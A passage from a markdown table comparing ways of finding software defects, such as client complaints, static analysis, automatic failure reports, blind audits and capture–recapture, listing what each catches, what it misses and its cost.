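|---|---|---|---|
| Client complaints | Defects that clients notice and report, including some bugs of intent | Most defects, especially rare or quiet ones | Low |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns and code that is inconsistent with itself | Most logic bugs and nearly all bugs of intent | Low, plus time to sort out false alarms |
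| Follow-up fixes | Defects that somebody found and repaired | Defects nobody has found, and repairs recorded as new features | Low if developers link each fix to its cause |
| Automatic failure reports | Crashes, freezes and failed installations | Wrong results and bugs of intent | Moderate to set up, and needs users' consent |
| Blind audit without the client | Logic bugs and visible departures from the request | Misunderstandings that the assessors share | About 1,740 hours for 435 changes per group |
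| Blind audit with questions to the client | The same, plus bugs of intent in the cases shown | Cases nobody thought to show, and wishes the client has forgotten | The same, plus the client's time |
| Capture–recapture | A rough minimum for the defects that both reviewers missed | Defects that are hard for every reviewer to find | A second, separate review |
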